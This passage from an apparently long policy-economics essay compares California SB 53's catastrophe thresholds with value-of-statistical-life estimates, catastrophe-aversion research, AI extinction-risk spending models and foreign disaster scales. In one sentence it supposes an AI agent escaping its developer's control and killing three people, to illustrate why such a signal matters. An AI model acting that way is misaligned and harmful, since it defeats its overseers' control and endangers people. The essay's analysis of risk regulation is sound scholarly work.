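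Fifty serious injuries alone are therefore worth about $75 million on this scale, less than a thirteenth of the dollar test. A chemical release that seriously injures 51 people qualifies as a catastrophe under SB 53, but a cyberattack would have to destroy property worth more than 13 times as much as those injuries, in VSL terms, to qualify. The implied rate of $20 million per casualty is 1.4 times the value of a death and 13 times the value of a serious injury. The objection that the threshold undervalues people is therefore mistaken for disasters that cause mostly injuries.

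The fractions also give a dollar value per death for the mixed case of 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries. Each serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death, so the casualties amount to 10 + 41 × 0.105, or 14.3 equivalent deaths. Dividing $1 billion by 14.3 gives about $70 million per equivalent death. This is between the $20 million from treating all 51 casualties as deaths and the $100 million from ignoring the injured.

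The statute's "serious injury" is a legal phrase that may not match grade 3 on a medical scale; a court could read it to include grade 2 or to require something nearer grade 4. The fractions also leave out costs that FMCSA adds separately, such as medical bills, lost productivity and legal fees, so the $75 million underestimates the full loss. FEMA's 2009 values suggest that the order of magnitude is about right. They are $1.09 million for a hospitalized victim and $5.8 million for a death, a fraction of 0.19, which falls between the Transportation Department's serious and severe grades.

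### Adjusting a VSL for income

People with more money generally pay more for safety, so a VSL estimated in one population needs adjusting before anyone applies it to a richer or poorer one. The usual formula is:

VSL in place B = VSL in place A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by one percent. If ε is 1, a place with half the income has half the VSL. If ε is below 1, the VSL falls proportionally less than income, and if ε is above 1, it falls proportionally more.

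The Transportation Department uses the same relation to update its VSL over time, with an extra term for inflation. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose by 3.23% and real median earnings by 1.79%. With an elasticity of 1, the VSL rose from $9.1 million to $9.6 million (9.1 × 1.0323 × 1.0179).

Economists disagree widely about the exponent. For a major study of the Clean Air Act, EPA used 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0. The economists Viscusi and Aldy estimated 0.5 to 0.6 in 2003, and the Transportation Department used 0.55 until later studies pointed much higher. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak found 1.44 overall in 2010, and Costa and Kahn found 1.5 to 1.6 in 2004. The department settled on 1.0 in 2013 as a compromise, and HHS uses 1.0 too. The choice has little effect on a few years of slow growth but a large one between places with very different incomes, as the figures for a place with half the average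 US income show:

| Elasticity | VSL at half the US income, starting from $14.2 million |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | $13.4 million |
| 0.40 | $10.8 million |
| 0.55 | $9.7 million |
| 1.0 | $7.1 million |
| 1.44 | $5.2 million |
| 1.6 | $4.7 million |

A single exponent may be too simple. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak found an income elasticity of 2.24 among low earners and 1.23 among high earners, which suggests that a given percentage drop in income lowers the VSL by a larger percentage for poorer people.

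American agencies use the formula to adjust for income growth over time, not for income differences between groups of Americans. The Transportation Department uses the same value for every death nationwide, whatever the victim's income. EPA's outside science advisers supported raising the VSL as the country gets richer but opposed adjusting it for income differences at a given moment. The Transportation Department also notes that most estimates of the elasticity come from comparing richer and poorer workers at one time, and that nobody can say with confidence whether the same elasticity applies when a whole population grows richer.

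## Why the value of a statistical life can mislead here

Adjusting for income helps in choosing the right VSL, but it doesn't justify comparing any VSL with a catastrophe threshold. The VSL is a price for small changes in risk, while SB 53's threshold is defined by the size of an event. The threshold also joins its two tests with "or", so it never adds lives and dollars together. And a VSL of $13.7 million per death is the same whether 50 people die in one attack or in 50 separate accidents.

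### Pricing a risk and sizing an event

An agency that uses the VSL needs to know how likely a disaster is. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that would kill 51 people. That is 0.051 expected deaths, or about $700,000 at $13.7 million per death. If the chance were 1 in 10, the figure would be about $70 million. SB 53's casualty test gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on how many people the attack would kill or seriously injure.

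This matters less for comparing the casualty test with the dollar test. If an attack that would kill 51 people and a cyberattack that would destroy $1.001 billion of property have the same probability, *p*, their expected losses are *p* × 51 × $13.7 million and *p* × $1.001 billion. The first loss is about 70% of the second, whatever the value of *p*. The VSL is therefore enough to rank two equally likely outcomes, but working out how much to spend on preventing either requires an estimate of *p*.

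EPA warns that the VSL does not cover certain death, and *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of how people and regulators judge large disasters, suggests that someone sure to die might pay anything to escape. But 50 deaths among 340 million Americans is a risk of about 1 in 7 million for each person. Even an attack that killed 34,000 of them at random would be a risk of 1 in 10,000, similar to the yearly risk of death in a dangerous job.

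The VSL applies reasonably well to the deaths in the casualty test as long as nobody can tell beforehand who the victims would be. It applies less well when the danger falls on a small group. If the 50 victims would all come from the 1,000 people who live beside a chemical plant, each resident faces a 5% chance of death, and we can't infer from wage studies what they would pay to avoid it.

### No fixed price fits an "or" test

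Under SB 53, a disaster that kills 51 people and destroys no property is a catastrophe, but one that kills 49 people and destroys $999 million of property is not. At $13.7 million per death, the second disaster has a total cost of about $1.67 billion, more than twice the first's total of about $0.7 billion.

Changing the price per life does not solve the problem. If a single price, *v*, governed the definition, an event would count as a catastrophe whenever its damage plus *v* times its deaths reached some total, *T*. The 49-death disaster has to fall short of *T*, which gives a condition for each test (in millions of dollars):

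- The disaster with 51 deaths and no damage has to reach *T*, so 49*v* + 999 < 51*v*, and *v* must be more than $499.5 million per life.
- A cyberattack that destroys $1.001 billion and kills nobody also has to reach *T*, so 49*v* + 999 < 1,001, and *v* must be less than about $41,000 per life.

No number is both above $499.5 million and below $41,000, so SB 53's boundary doesn't correspond to any price per life, including $20 million.

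On a graph with deaths on the horizontal axis and damage on the vertical axis, the events that SB 53 leaves out fill a rectangle 50 deaths wide and $1 billion tall. A fixed price per life would instead set the threshold at a sloping line. At the implied exchange rate of $20 million per death, that line joins the rectangle's bottom right corner to its top left. The two thresholds treat events that only kill or only destroy the same way, but the fixed price would also cover every mixed event in the upper right half of the rectangle.

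Mixed events are not unusual. Martin and Pindyck note in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* that nuclear terrorism would probably cause both death and destruction, as earthquakes, storms and floods do. But at $13.7 million per death, the costliest event that SB 53 excludes has 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, a total loss of $1.685 billion. Any costlier disaster meets at least one test, so the "or" between the two tests produces odd results only for events with total losses between about $0.7 billion and $1.7 billion.

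Legislators may have had good practical reasons for accepting those odd results. An official can check the death toll and the damage estimate against separate thresholds, while a weighted total would have forced the state to write a dollar value for a life into law.

### One test for weapons and another for cyberattacks

The implied rate could also be a by-product of two unrelated decisions. SB 53's list of dangerous conduct includes helping someone build a biological weapon, which threatens lives, and unsupervised theft or extortion, which threatens money. A drafter might have settled on 50 deaths as the threshold for a catastrophic weapons attack, then separately settled on $1 billion in losses for a cyberattack. In that case, nobody compared deaths with dollars. Similarly, dividing a bridge's 40-ton weight limit by its 4-meter height limit gives an "implied rate" of 10 tons per meter,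 but the engineers who set the limits never chose that rate.

SB 53's wording only partly supports this theory, because both tests apply to every kind of conduct on the list. A radiological attack that hurts nobody but makes $2 billion of buildings unusable meets the dollar test, and a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and kills 60 patients meets the casualty test. Evidence of what the drafters intended would have to come from the legislative record, not the arithmetic.

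The bridge comparison is also imperfect, because a company with one safety team has to choose between testing a model's knowledge of pathogens and testing its skill at breaking into banks, while nobody chooses between tons and meters. The by-product theory explains where the ratio came from, and it's a good reason not to call $20 million California's opinion about the value of life, but the ratio could still affect how companies divide their testing.

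### Whether 50 deaths at once are worse than 50 separate deaths

Regulators use the VSL mostly for deaths that happen one or a few at a time, in traffic, at work or from dirty air. SB 53 counts only casualties from a single incident. If people regard 50 deaths in one disaster as worse than 50 scattered deaths, then $13.7 million is too low a value to use in the casualty test, and the gap between it and $20 million might reflect the extra weight people give to a catastrophe.

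Rheinberger and Treich define this attitude by comparing risks that have the same expected number of deaths. One risk is more catastrophic than another if its possible death tolls are more spread out, with a greater chance of no deaths and a greater chance of very many. Formally, the number of deaths *d* is more catastrophic than *d*′ if E[*f*(*d*)] ≤ E[*f*(*d*′)] for every concave function *f*, one whose graph bends downward, such as a square root. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk, catastrophe acceptance is a preference for the more spread-out risk, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference between them.

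The rule that the US President and Vice President do not fly together reflects catastrophe aversion, because its purpose is to avoid losing both leaders at once. Suppose any flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If the two share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly separately, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way. In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling made the opposite case for a family of four that must fly when one of four planes is defective. He argued that they should take the same plane, since each person's risk is the same either way and almost nobody would be left to grieve.

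Standard cost-benefit analysis is catastrophe neutral, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by the VSL and ignores how those deaths are distributed across possible outcomes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrates this with three hazards. One has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last will certainly kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths, so at $13.7 million per death an agency would value removing each at $2.74 billion. Sunstein thinks the first deserves priority, because losing most of a country's people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

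Analyses often build in such a preference by making the social cost of *N* deaths in one event proportional to *N*^α. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If α is above 1, one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same death toll, and if α is below 1, it's less bad. The table applies several exponents to a 50-death event at $13.7 million per separate death.

| Exponent α | Separate deaths that would be as bad | Value of the 50-death event | Value per death |
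|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 27 | $366 million | $7.3 million |
| 1 | 50 | $685 million | $13.7 million |
| 1.1 | 74 | $1.01 billion | $20.3 million |
| 1.2 | 109 | $1.5 billion | $30 million |
| 2 | 2,500 | $34 billion | $685 million |

An exponent of only about 1.1 would raise the price per death from $13.7 million to SB 53's $20 million, so someone defending the threshold might say that it includes a small premium for catastrophe. That defense depends on whether people actually place more value on preventing a death when it is part of a catastrophe.

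### What surveys show about large disasters

People mostly don't seem to be catastrophe averse. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives, as an official would. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

In the survey closest to SB 53's scale, researchers in 1995 asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate ones were. When the researchers offered a fixed safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents. In a 1984 survey of several hundred students, more than 70% preferred reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person to reducing the frequency of accidents that kill 300,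 even though reducing the large accidents implied a 10% cut in expected deaths.

Officials may weigh large accidents differently from the public. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent single-death traffic accidents, but about 40% of public administrators preferred to prevent large accidents, about 40% preferred to prevent small ones, and the rest had no preference. A French study of 22 senior administrators found strong catastrophe aversion, though they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their own duties. The remaining evidence for aversion comes partly from a survey about nuclear power, in which respondents focused on how many people an accident would kill and paid little attention to its probability. A nuclear accident is rare and beyond any individual's control, so it resembles an AI-assisted weapons attack more closely than a train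 crash does.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. In a problem by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless officials act. They can choose a program in which 400 people are certain to die and 200 to live, or a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the question described the results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, which is the more catastrophic option. When it described them as lives saved, 72% chose the certain program. A later version gave both descriptions together, and 43% chose the certain program. Someone drafting a threshold could cite either of the original results with equal justification.

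Fairness explains some of the apparent catastrophe acceptance. In one experiment from 1988, 100 islanders each face a 15% risk of dying from a disease, and a public health officer has a limited amount of serum. Giving everyone the same dose cuts each person's risk to 10%. Giving it all to 50 northerners cuts their risk to 5% and leaves the southerners at 15%. Ten people are expected to die in both cases, and 52 of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable, with a standard deviation of 3.0 deaths instead of 2.96. But the respondents almost certainly cared about treating the islanders alike, and their views of which option was fairer matched their choices nearly perfectly.

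Rheinberger and Treich consider this kind of inequity aversion perhaps the most important explanation of the overall pattern. They acknowledge that all the surveys are hypothetical, that ordinary people rarely have to think like social planners, and that the questions usually ignore cost. Some respondents in a Swiss researcher's road-safety study gave another reason. They would hold officials responsible for a series of small accidents but regarded rare large ones as random. That excuse would be harder to accept for a disaster whose risk a developer had a legal duty to assess.

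That study also supplied the 0.84 in the table above, from scenarios with one to six road deaths a year. Applying it to a 50-death biological attack would be reckless, but so would assuming an exponent of 1.1 or 1.2 without evidence. People's stated preferences suggest that preventing 50 deaths in one event is worth about as much as preventing 50 single deaths, give or take a factor of two, and the evidence leans toward it being worth less.

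### Theory doesn't settle the question

The usual ways of adding up people's welfare don't support catastrophe aversion, though philosophers and economists might say that regulators should be catastrophe averse whatever the public thinks. Suppose a coin toss determines whether two people live or die. In case A, heads saves both and tails kills both. In case B, heads kills one of them and tails kills the other. In case C, the first person lives and the second dies whichever way the coin lands. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's expected welfare, rates all three cases equally, although A risks the most deaths at once and C is the least fair.

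Economists have designed welfare functions that rate A as worse than B, but these functions make the evaluation of a policy depend on how well off unaffected people are, which many scholars find hard to defend. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney also showed in 1980 that avoiding catastrophe conflicts with spreading risk equally. Making a large death toll less likely can mean concentrating the risk on a few people, as in the serum example, where the unequal doses gave the narrower range of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it isn't clear whether people should be catastrophe averse.

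Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, go further, arguing that no function of the number of deaths, whatever its exponent, adequately describes an accident's effect on society. This is partly because an accident signals future trouble. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and killed three people, the evidence that such an escape is possible would matter more than the three deaths.

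This criticism applies equally to the VSL, which ignores signals altogether, and to the casualty test, whose threshold of 50 counts only deaths and injuries. SB 53 deals with signals in its reporting rules, under which a loss of control that injures one person must be reported. A price per life, with or without a premium for large events, would not capture the purpose of those rules.

### Whether dread raises the price

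People might also pay more to avoid some causes of death than others, regardless of how many die at once. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, considered which VSL an agency should use for homeland security rules. The best estimates at the time averaged about $6.5 million, and many came from studies of workplace risks. People dread terrorism more than workplace accidents, the probability of an attack is harder to know, and victims have less control over the risk and haven't accepted it voluntarily. Robinson and colleagues concluded that these differences might raise the right VSL, possibly to twice the usual figure.

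All of those features apply to an AI-assisted attack. Doubling $13.7 million gives $27.4 million per death, so 50 deaths would be worth $1.37 billion, and $1 billion would equal about 36 deaths. On that basis, SB 53's casualty test would be harder to meet than its dollar test, and critics could fairly say that the threshold undervalues a life. However, doubling is the upper end of what the economists suggest, and they qualify it with "possibly."

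A survey by the economist W. Kip Viscusi gives less reason to double the value of a statistical life. He asked a nationally representative sample to make a series of choices between preventing different kinds of deaths, with traffic deaths as the common reference point. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi Looks at Values Assigned to Fatalities*, people valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural disaster death, and about the same as preventing a traffic death.

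Federal officials apply the Transportation Department's VSL to traffic deaths, so this suggests using it for terrorism deaths without adjustment. A natural disaster death would be worth only about half as much, around $7 million, even though natural disasters often kill many people at once. The higher figure for terrorism is therefore not due simply to many people dying together.

Respondents may dread terrorism more than the equal values for terrorism and traffic deaths suggest. Traffic is a much greater danger to the average respondent, so people who chose to prevent traffic deaths may have been protecting themselves. A respondent with no personal stake might have placed a higher value on preventing terrorism deaths. Still, SB 53's ratio is about 1.5 times the 2024 VSL, which falls within the range from no premium to a doubling.

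### Catastrophes large enough to change the price

Using one price per life also assumes that the disaster is small compared with the economy. Martin and Pindyck call larger disasters "non-marginal". Their earlier work modeled a catastrophe as an event that reduces consumption by destroying part of the capital stock (factories, buildings and equipment) or making it less productive. They showed that analyzing such catastrophes one at a time can lead to policies that are far from optimal, because money spent on preventing one leaves people poorer and so changes what they would pay to prevent the next. They also developed a rule for deciding which ones to avert.

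Most earlier economic models of catastrophe included only lost consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* adds deaths, because a severe pandemic would do most of its damage by killing a significant fraction of the population, not by ruining buildings. A $1 billion loss shared across the United States costs each person about $3, while the harm from 50 deaths falls almost entirely on 50 people. Comparing the two kinds of harm requires a conversion rate, and the VSL can supply one if the question is what people would pay beforehand, when everyone still shares the risk.

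A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, roughly $56,000 in 2023. A pandemic that killed 0.3% of the population would therefore be as bad as losing 0.003 × 180, or 54%, of a year's consumption. SB 53's threshold is far smaller, since fifty deaths come to less than 0.003% of a year's consumption and $1 billion in damage to about 0.005%. Neither loss is big enough to change what a dollar is worth to people. Even $200 billion, the lowest natural reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions," is only about 1% of annual consumption.

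The problem is serious at the other end of the scale, where everyone could die. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the VSL to ask how much the United States should pay to make AI less likely to kill everyone. He starts by multiplying a VSL of $10 million by a 1% risk of death, which makes avoiding that risk worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Because that sum protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life and people could pay it over a decade or two, the calculation suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year might be reasonable.

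Jones then builds a model in which people choose how much to spend over ten years to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. A linear shortcut gives the best share of GDP to spend in a few steps:

1. By the end of the ten years, an average 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so the value of life falls from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years' consumption.
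2. The removable risk is half of 1%, and 120 × 0.005 = 0.6, so people would pay 60% of a year's GDP to remove it.
3. Since spending is only partly effective, the formula subtracts 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.2, which leaves 40% of GDP.

Jones points out that a result this large invalidates the approximations that produced it. Solving the model properly gives 15.8%. The table compares the two methods at three levels of risk. The linear figure in the bottom row comes from putting a 2% risk into the same formula.

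| Extinction risk without any spending | Linear shortcut | Full solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 10% of GDP | 8.3% of GDP |
| 1% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 100% | 23.2% |

The shortcut works tolerably at half a percent but is useless at 2%, where it implies spending so much on safety that people couldn't afford food. Part of the error arises because the shortcut ignores diminishing returns to safety spending, a problem separate from the VSL. Accounting for diminishing returns while keeping the value of life fixed in dollars lowers the middle figure from 40% to about 21%. It falls the rest of the way, to 15.8%, because people who give up a large part of their income need each remaining dollar more. In Jones's model, someone who gave up 40% of their income would value an extra dollar 2.8 times as highly as before, so a life previously worth $10 million would be worth only $3.6 million.

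The case for spending a lot still holds after the correction. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the best share of GDP to spend was 8.1%, although it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones placed no value on future generations in these simulations.

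The VSL alone also cannot settle the larger question of how much extinction risk to accept for faster economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year of use. He values a year of life at about six times annual consumption, in line with a VSL of $10 million. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income (logarithmic utility), they should use the AI for 40 years, multiplying their consumption by 55 and accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. Under another, in which the value of extra income falls faster, they should stop after four and a half years and accept a risk of only 4%, even though the value of life today is the same in both cases.

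SB 53's definition covers every outcome from 51 deaths to human extinction, but the $20 million ratio describes only the lower end, where multiplying by a VSL is safe. Multiplying $20 million by eight billion people gives $160 quadrillion, which is meaningless as a price because nobody could ever pay it.

### The case for comparing anyway

Even if the drafters never thought about a price per life, a threshold that treats two outcomes as equally grave can push people to treat them equally when companies allocate their limited staff, testing time and money. This is the best argument for the VSL comparison.

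If one safety program prevents a death for every $100 million it spends and another does so for every $10 million, moving $100 million from the first to the second would allow one death and prevent ten. People die because of this mismatch even if whoever set the budgets had no price in mind. Economists compare the implied price of a life across programs to find such mismatches, and there is no obvious reason to exempt AI thresholds from the comparison.

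A developer might have time to build only one of two safeguards. One would cut the probability of a 51-death weapons attack by one percentage point, and the other would cut the probability of a cyberattack that destroys $1.001 billion by the same amount. If the only measure is the chance of a catastrophe under SB 53, the two safeguards are equally good. At $13.7 million per death, the first prevents an expected loss of about $7 million and the second about $10 million. The difference is modest, and raising the value per death by a reasonable amount to account for dread would remove it.

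The same test gives a much larger gap for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. At the lowest natural readings of its two figures, severe harm begins at 2,000 people killed or gravely injured or $200 billion in economic damage. If all 2,000 people died, cutting the probability of such an attack by one percentage point would prevent an expected loss of $274 million. Cutting the probability of the economic disaster by the same amount would prevent an expected loss of $2 billion, more than seven times as much. If some of the 2,000 survived with injuries, the gap would be wider.

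A high implied rate needs a defense even if it seems generous to human life, because money also buys safety. A cyberattack that caused $199 billion in economic damage would fall just short of severe harm on that reading, yet at the 2025 VSL of $14.2 million, Americans would give up that much to avoid about 14,000 expected deaths. A very high dollar test therefore excludes losses that people would consider equivalent to thousands of lives.

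OpenAI may have good reasons for the ratio it chose. Economic damage includes lost sales as well as wrecked equipment, and businesses can recover some of it later, whereas deaths are permanent. The company has published its reasons for setting the bar high, but not for choosing this ratio between the two figures. A factor of seven is large enough that readers can reasonably expect a reason.

This argument has limits. SB 53's definition determines which risks a company must assess and write about, but the company decides how much effort to put into each one. A developer may work hard on risks that fall below the threshold, or spend ten times as much on the risk of biological attacks as on the risk of cyberattacks because it believes biological attacks are more likely. The argument is strongest where staff have little else to go on, such as when deciding which of two borderline scenarios to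 study first.

### What the comparison can properly show

The comparison is best used to find large mismatches between events that only kill people and events that only destroy property. A mismatch is worth noticing if it is larger than the uncertainty about the right price per death. HHS's estimates run from $6.6 million to $21.5 million per death, and doubling the high estimate to account for dread extends the range to $43 million. When every casualty is a death, the enacted state laws and the drafts they replaced imply rates of $10 million or $20 million per death, which fall inside that range. The lowest natural readings of OpenAI's two figures give $100 million per person, more than twice the top of the range, and the highest gives $450 million, more than ten times the top.

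Comparing the rate with the range can't prove that the drafters chose well or badly, but a rate outside the range is a reason to ask them for an explanation. The comparison also doesn't help decide how large a disaster should have to be to count as a catastrophe, because a low threshold and a high one can imply the same rate.

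## Lives and money in other disaster rules

Governments paired deaths with money long before anyone regulated AI, in rules for factory explosions, chemical leaks and national emergencies. SB 53's $20 million per death is high compared with the rates below, which run from about $0.5 million in China's accident rules to about $13 million at the top of the UK's risk scale. Only Switzerland's officials state a price per death and build their scale from it. The other rates, like California's, come from dividing a money threshold by a death threshold.

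### Rules with alternative triggers

China's cabinet, the State Council, grades workplace accidents by deaths, serious injuries or financial loss. Article 3 of its *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (*生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*, 2007) sets four grades, and an accident needs to meet only one of the three tests to reach a grade. The last two columns show the lowest loss in each grade divided by the lowest number of deaths or serious injuries.

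| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss | Yuan per death | Yuan per serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more | 3.3 million | 1 million |
| Serious | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million | 3.3 million | 1 million |
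| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | None | None |

The rate per serious injury is 1 million yuan in all three upper grades, but the rate per death is 50% higher in the middle grade than in the other two. The State Council could have kept it constant by setting the middle grade's loss threshold at about 33 million yuan. It's hard to think of a reason why a death should be worth more in an accident that kills 10 people than in one that kills 3 or 30, so the simplest explanation is that officials preferred round numbers.

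China's top grade is much easier to reach than SB 53's threshold on money but only somewhat easier on deaths. At about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, 100 million yuan is $14 million, roughly a seventieth of SB 53's dollar threshold, while 30 deaths is more than half of its casualty threshold. On injuries, SB 53's threshold is easier to reach. An explosion that seriously injured 60 workers and killed nobody would meet it if an AI model had contributed in one of the listed ways, but would fall short of China's top grade.

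The European Union's Seveso III directive covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. It is named after the Italian town contaminated in 1976 by dioxin from a chemical plant. The EU's *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission* require governments to report an accident that meets any one of several tests. These include one death, six people injured on the site who each spend at least 24 hours in hospital, and a fire, explosion or leak involving at least 5% of a set quantity of a dangerous substance, even if nobody is hurt.

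The directive also has two tests for property damage, €2 million inside the site and €500,000 outside it. The lower figure makes sense as a way to learn about accidents that reach the neighbors, and the one-death test makes sense because the Commission wants to hear about every fatal accident. Dividing each property figure by one death gives two prices for a life, one four times the other, but that gap isn't evidence that the EU values lives differently inside and outside the site.

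The US government's work on critical infrastructure is a weaker source of comparisons. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that since fiscal year 2017 no more than 14 of 56 states and territories had sent updates in any one year to the federal program that identifies the most important sites, so the program's list depends partly on which states take part. In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the program, published a set of 55 critical functions of government and business. The set is meant to show how failures cascade from one sector to another, but it has no death and dollar figures from which to calculate an exchange rate.

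### Switzerland's stated price

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection publishes the value in Swiss francs that it assigns to a death. Its *National risk analysis methodology* (2026), which draws on earlier work in the Netherlands, the UK and other countries, explains how experts score disasters such as earthquakes, power shortages and terrorist attacks. They estimate the harm on 12 indicators, including deaths, injuries, property losses and loss of public confidence in government. The office then converts each indicator into francs at a fixed "marginal cost", roughly what society would pay to avoid one more unit of that harm, and adds up the results.

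One death is valued at CHF 7.4 million, up from CHF 6.2 million in the previous edition. The figure is a value of a statistical life (VSL) from research for the Federal Office for Spatial Development. The office also sets values for harms that VSL research doesn't cover, such as CHF 500 per person for a day without an essential service and CHF 330,000 for a year of damage to a square kilometer of ecosystem.

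Each indicator has eight severity classes, and each class boundary has the same value in francs for every indicator. The lowest class ends at 10 deaths or CHF 50 million in property losses, the next at 30 deaths or CHF 150 million, and so on up to 10,000 deaths or CHF 50 billion. The rate is always CHF 5 million per death. The office uses this figure instead of CHF 7.4 million to keep the class boundaries the same from one edition to the next. It adds the remaining CHF 2.4 million per death, for lost labor and consumer spending, directly to the total.

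Because the Swiss method adds harms together, it can rank the mixed disasters that SB 53 leaves out. At CHF 7.4 million per death and 0.83 francs to the dollar, a disaster with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage comes to about CHF 1.04 billion. An attack that kills 51 people and damages no property comes to CHF 377 million, although SB 53 covers it.

Swiss officials once gave deaths in larger disasters a higher monetary value. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *KATARISK Methode*, part of a 2003 national risk study, describes how analysts converted expected damage into money and then weighted it for aversion to catastrophes. The weights were 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 for five classes of event, so a death in the largest class counted 100 times as much as a death in the smallest. That is a high premium, given that most surveys find no public aversion to large disasters. The office now assigns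 the same monetary value to each death, whatever the size of the disaster, and discusses risk aversion as something to consider when interpreting the results.

### The UK's parallel scales

British officials also score disasters, but they don't state a price per death. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment. It rates each risk on seven dimensions, including human welfare, economic damage and security, and combines the ratings into a single impact score. Its example scales for deaths and economic cost appear below, along with each band's lowest cost divided by its lowest number of deaths.

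| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost | Implied rate per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2, limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3, moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4, significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

The rate roughly doubles with each score from 2 upward, because each cost band is ten times the one below it, while each band of deaths is only five times the one below. This is equivalent to a catastrophe-aversion exponent of 1.43 (log 10 ÷ log 5), well above the 1.1 that would turn the American VSL into SB 53's $20 million. But the register doesn't present the steps as a judgment about large disasters. It seems to use tenfold cost steps because they are easy to remember and suit rough estimates.

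The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* has the same scales. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July, seems to keep them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new scenario of a cyberattack on data centers has a "moderate" rating, meaning up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

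How officials combine the scores matters as much as the bands. Under a method since withdrawn, the UK Government's *National risk register of civil emergencies* averaged five scores, including one for deaths and one for economic harm. Averaging creates an exchange rate between the two, because a point lost on one scale offsets a point gained on the other. If that method used today's bands, raising the toll from 20 deaths to 100 would add one point, and cutting the economic cost from £500 million to £50 million would remove it. That trades 80 deaths for £450 million, or about £5.6 million per death. One band higher, 400 deaths trade for £4.5 billion, or about £11 million per death.

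The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the impact score differently, saying that the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions drive it. If the worst score determines the impact score, the method works much like the "or" in SB 53, and a modest death toll adds little to an event that is already an economic disaster.

SB 53's two thresholds fall in the same band of Britain's National Risk Register. An attack that kills 51 people scores 3 for deaths, and a loss of $1 billion, about £760 million, scores 3 for cost. The register labels that score "moderate" and reserves "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths or losses of tens of billions of pounds.

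### The rates in dollars

The table converts these pairs into dollars at approximate average exchange rates for 2025: 7.2 yuan, 0.83 Swiss francs, 0.76 pounds and 0.88 euros to the dollar. The Chinese and European amounts need no adjustment for inflation because they are still in force.

| Scale or rule | Deaths | Money | Dollars per death | Origin of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, top grade | 30 | $14 million | $0.5 million | Alternative triggers |
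| China, middle grade | 10 | $6.9 million | $0.7 million | Alternative triggers |
| EU, damage outside the site | 1 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | Alternative triggers |
| EU, damage inside the site | 1 | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | Alternative triggers |
| UK, score 3 | 41 | $132 million | $3.2 million | Parallel scales |
| UK, score 5 | 1,001 | $13 billion | $13 million | Parallel scales |
| Switzerland | Any number | $8.9 million for each death | $8.9 million | Stated price |
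| California SB 53 | More than 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | Alternative triggers |

SB 53's rate is about 1.5 times the highest British rate, 2.2 times the Swiss price and more than 40 times the rate in China's top grade. Compared with these rules, California's dollar threshold is high relative to its casualty threshold. At the Swiss price, $1 billion equals about 112 deaths, more than twice the number in SB 53.

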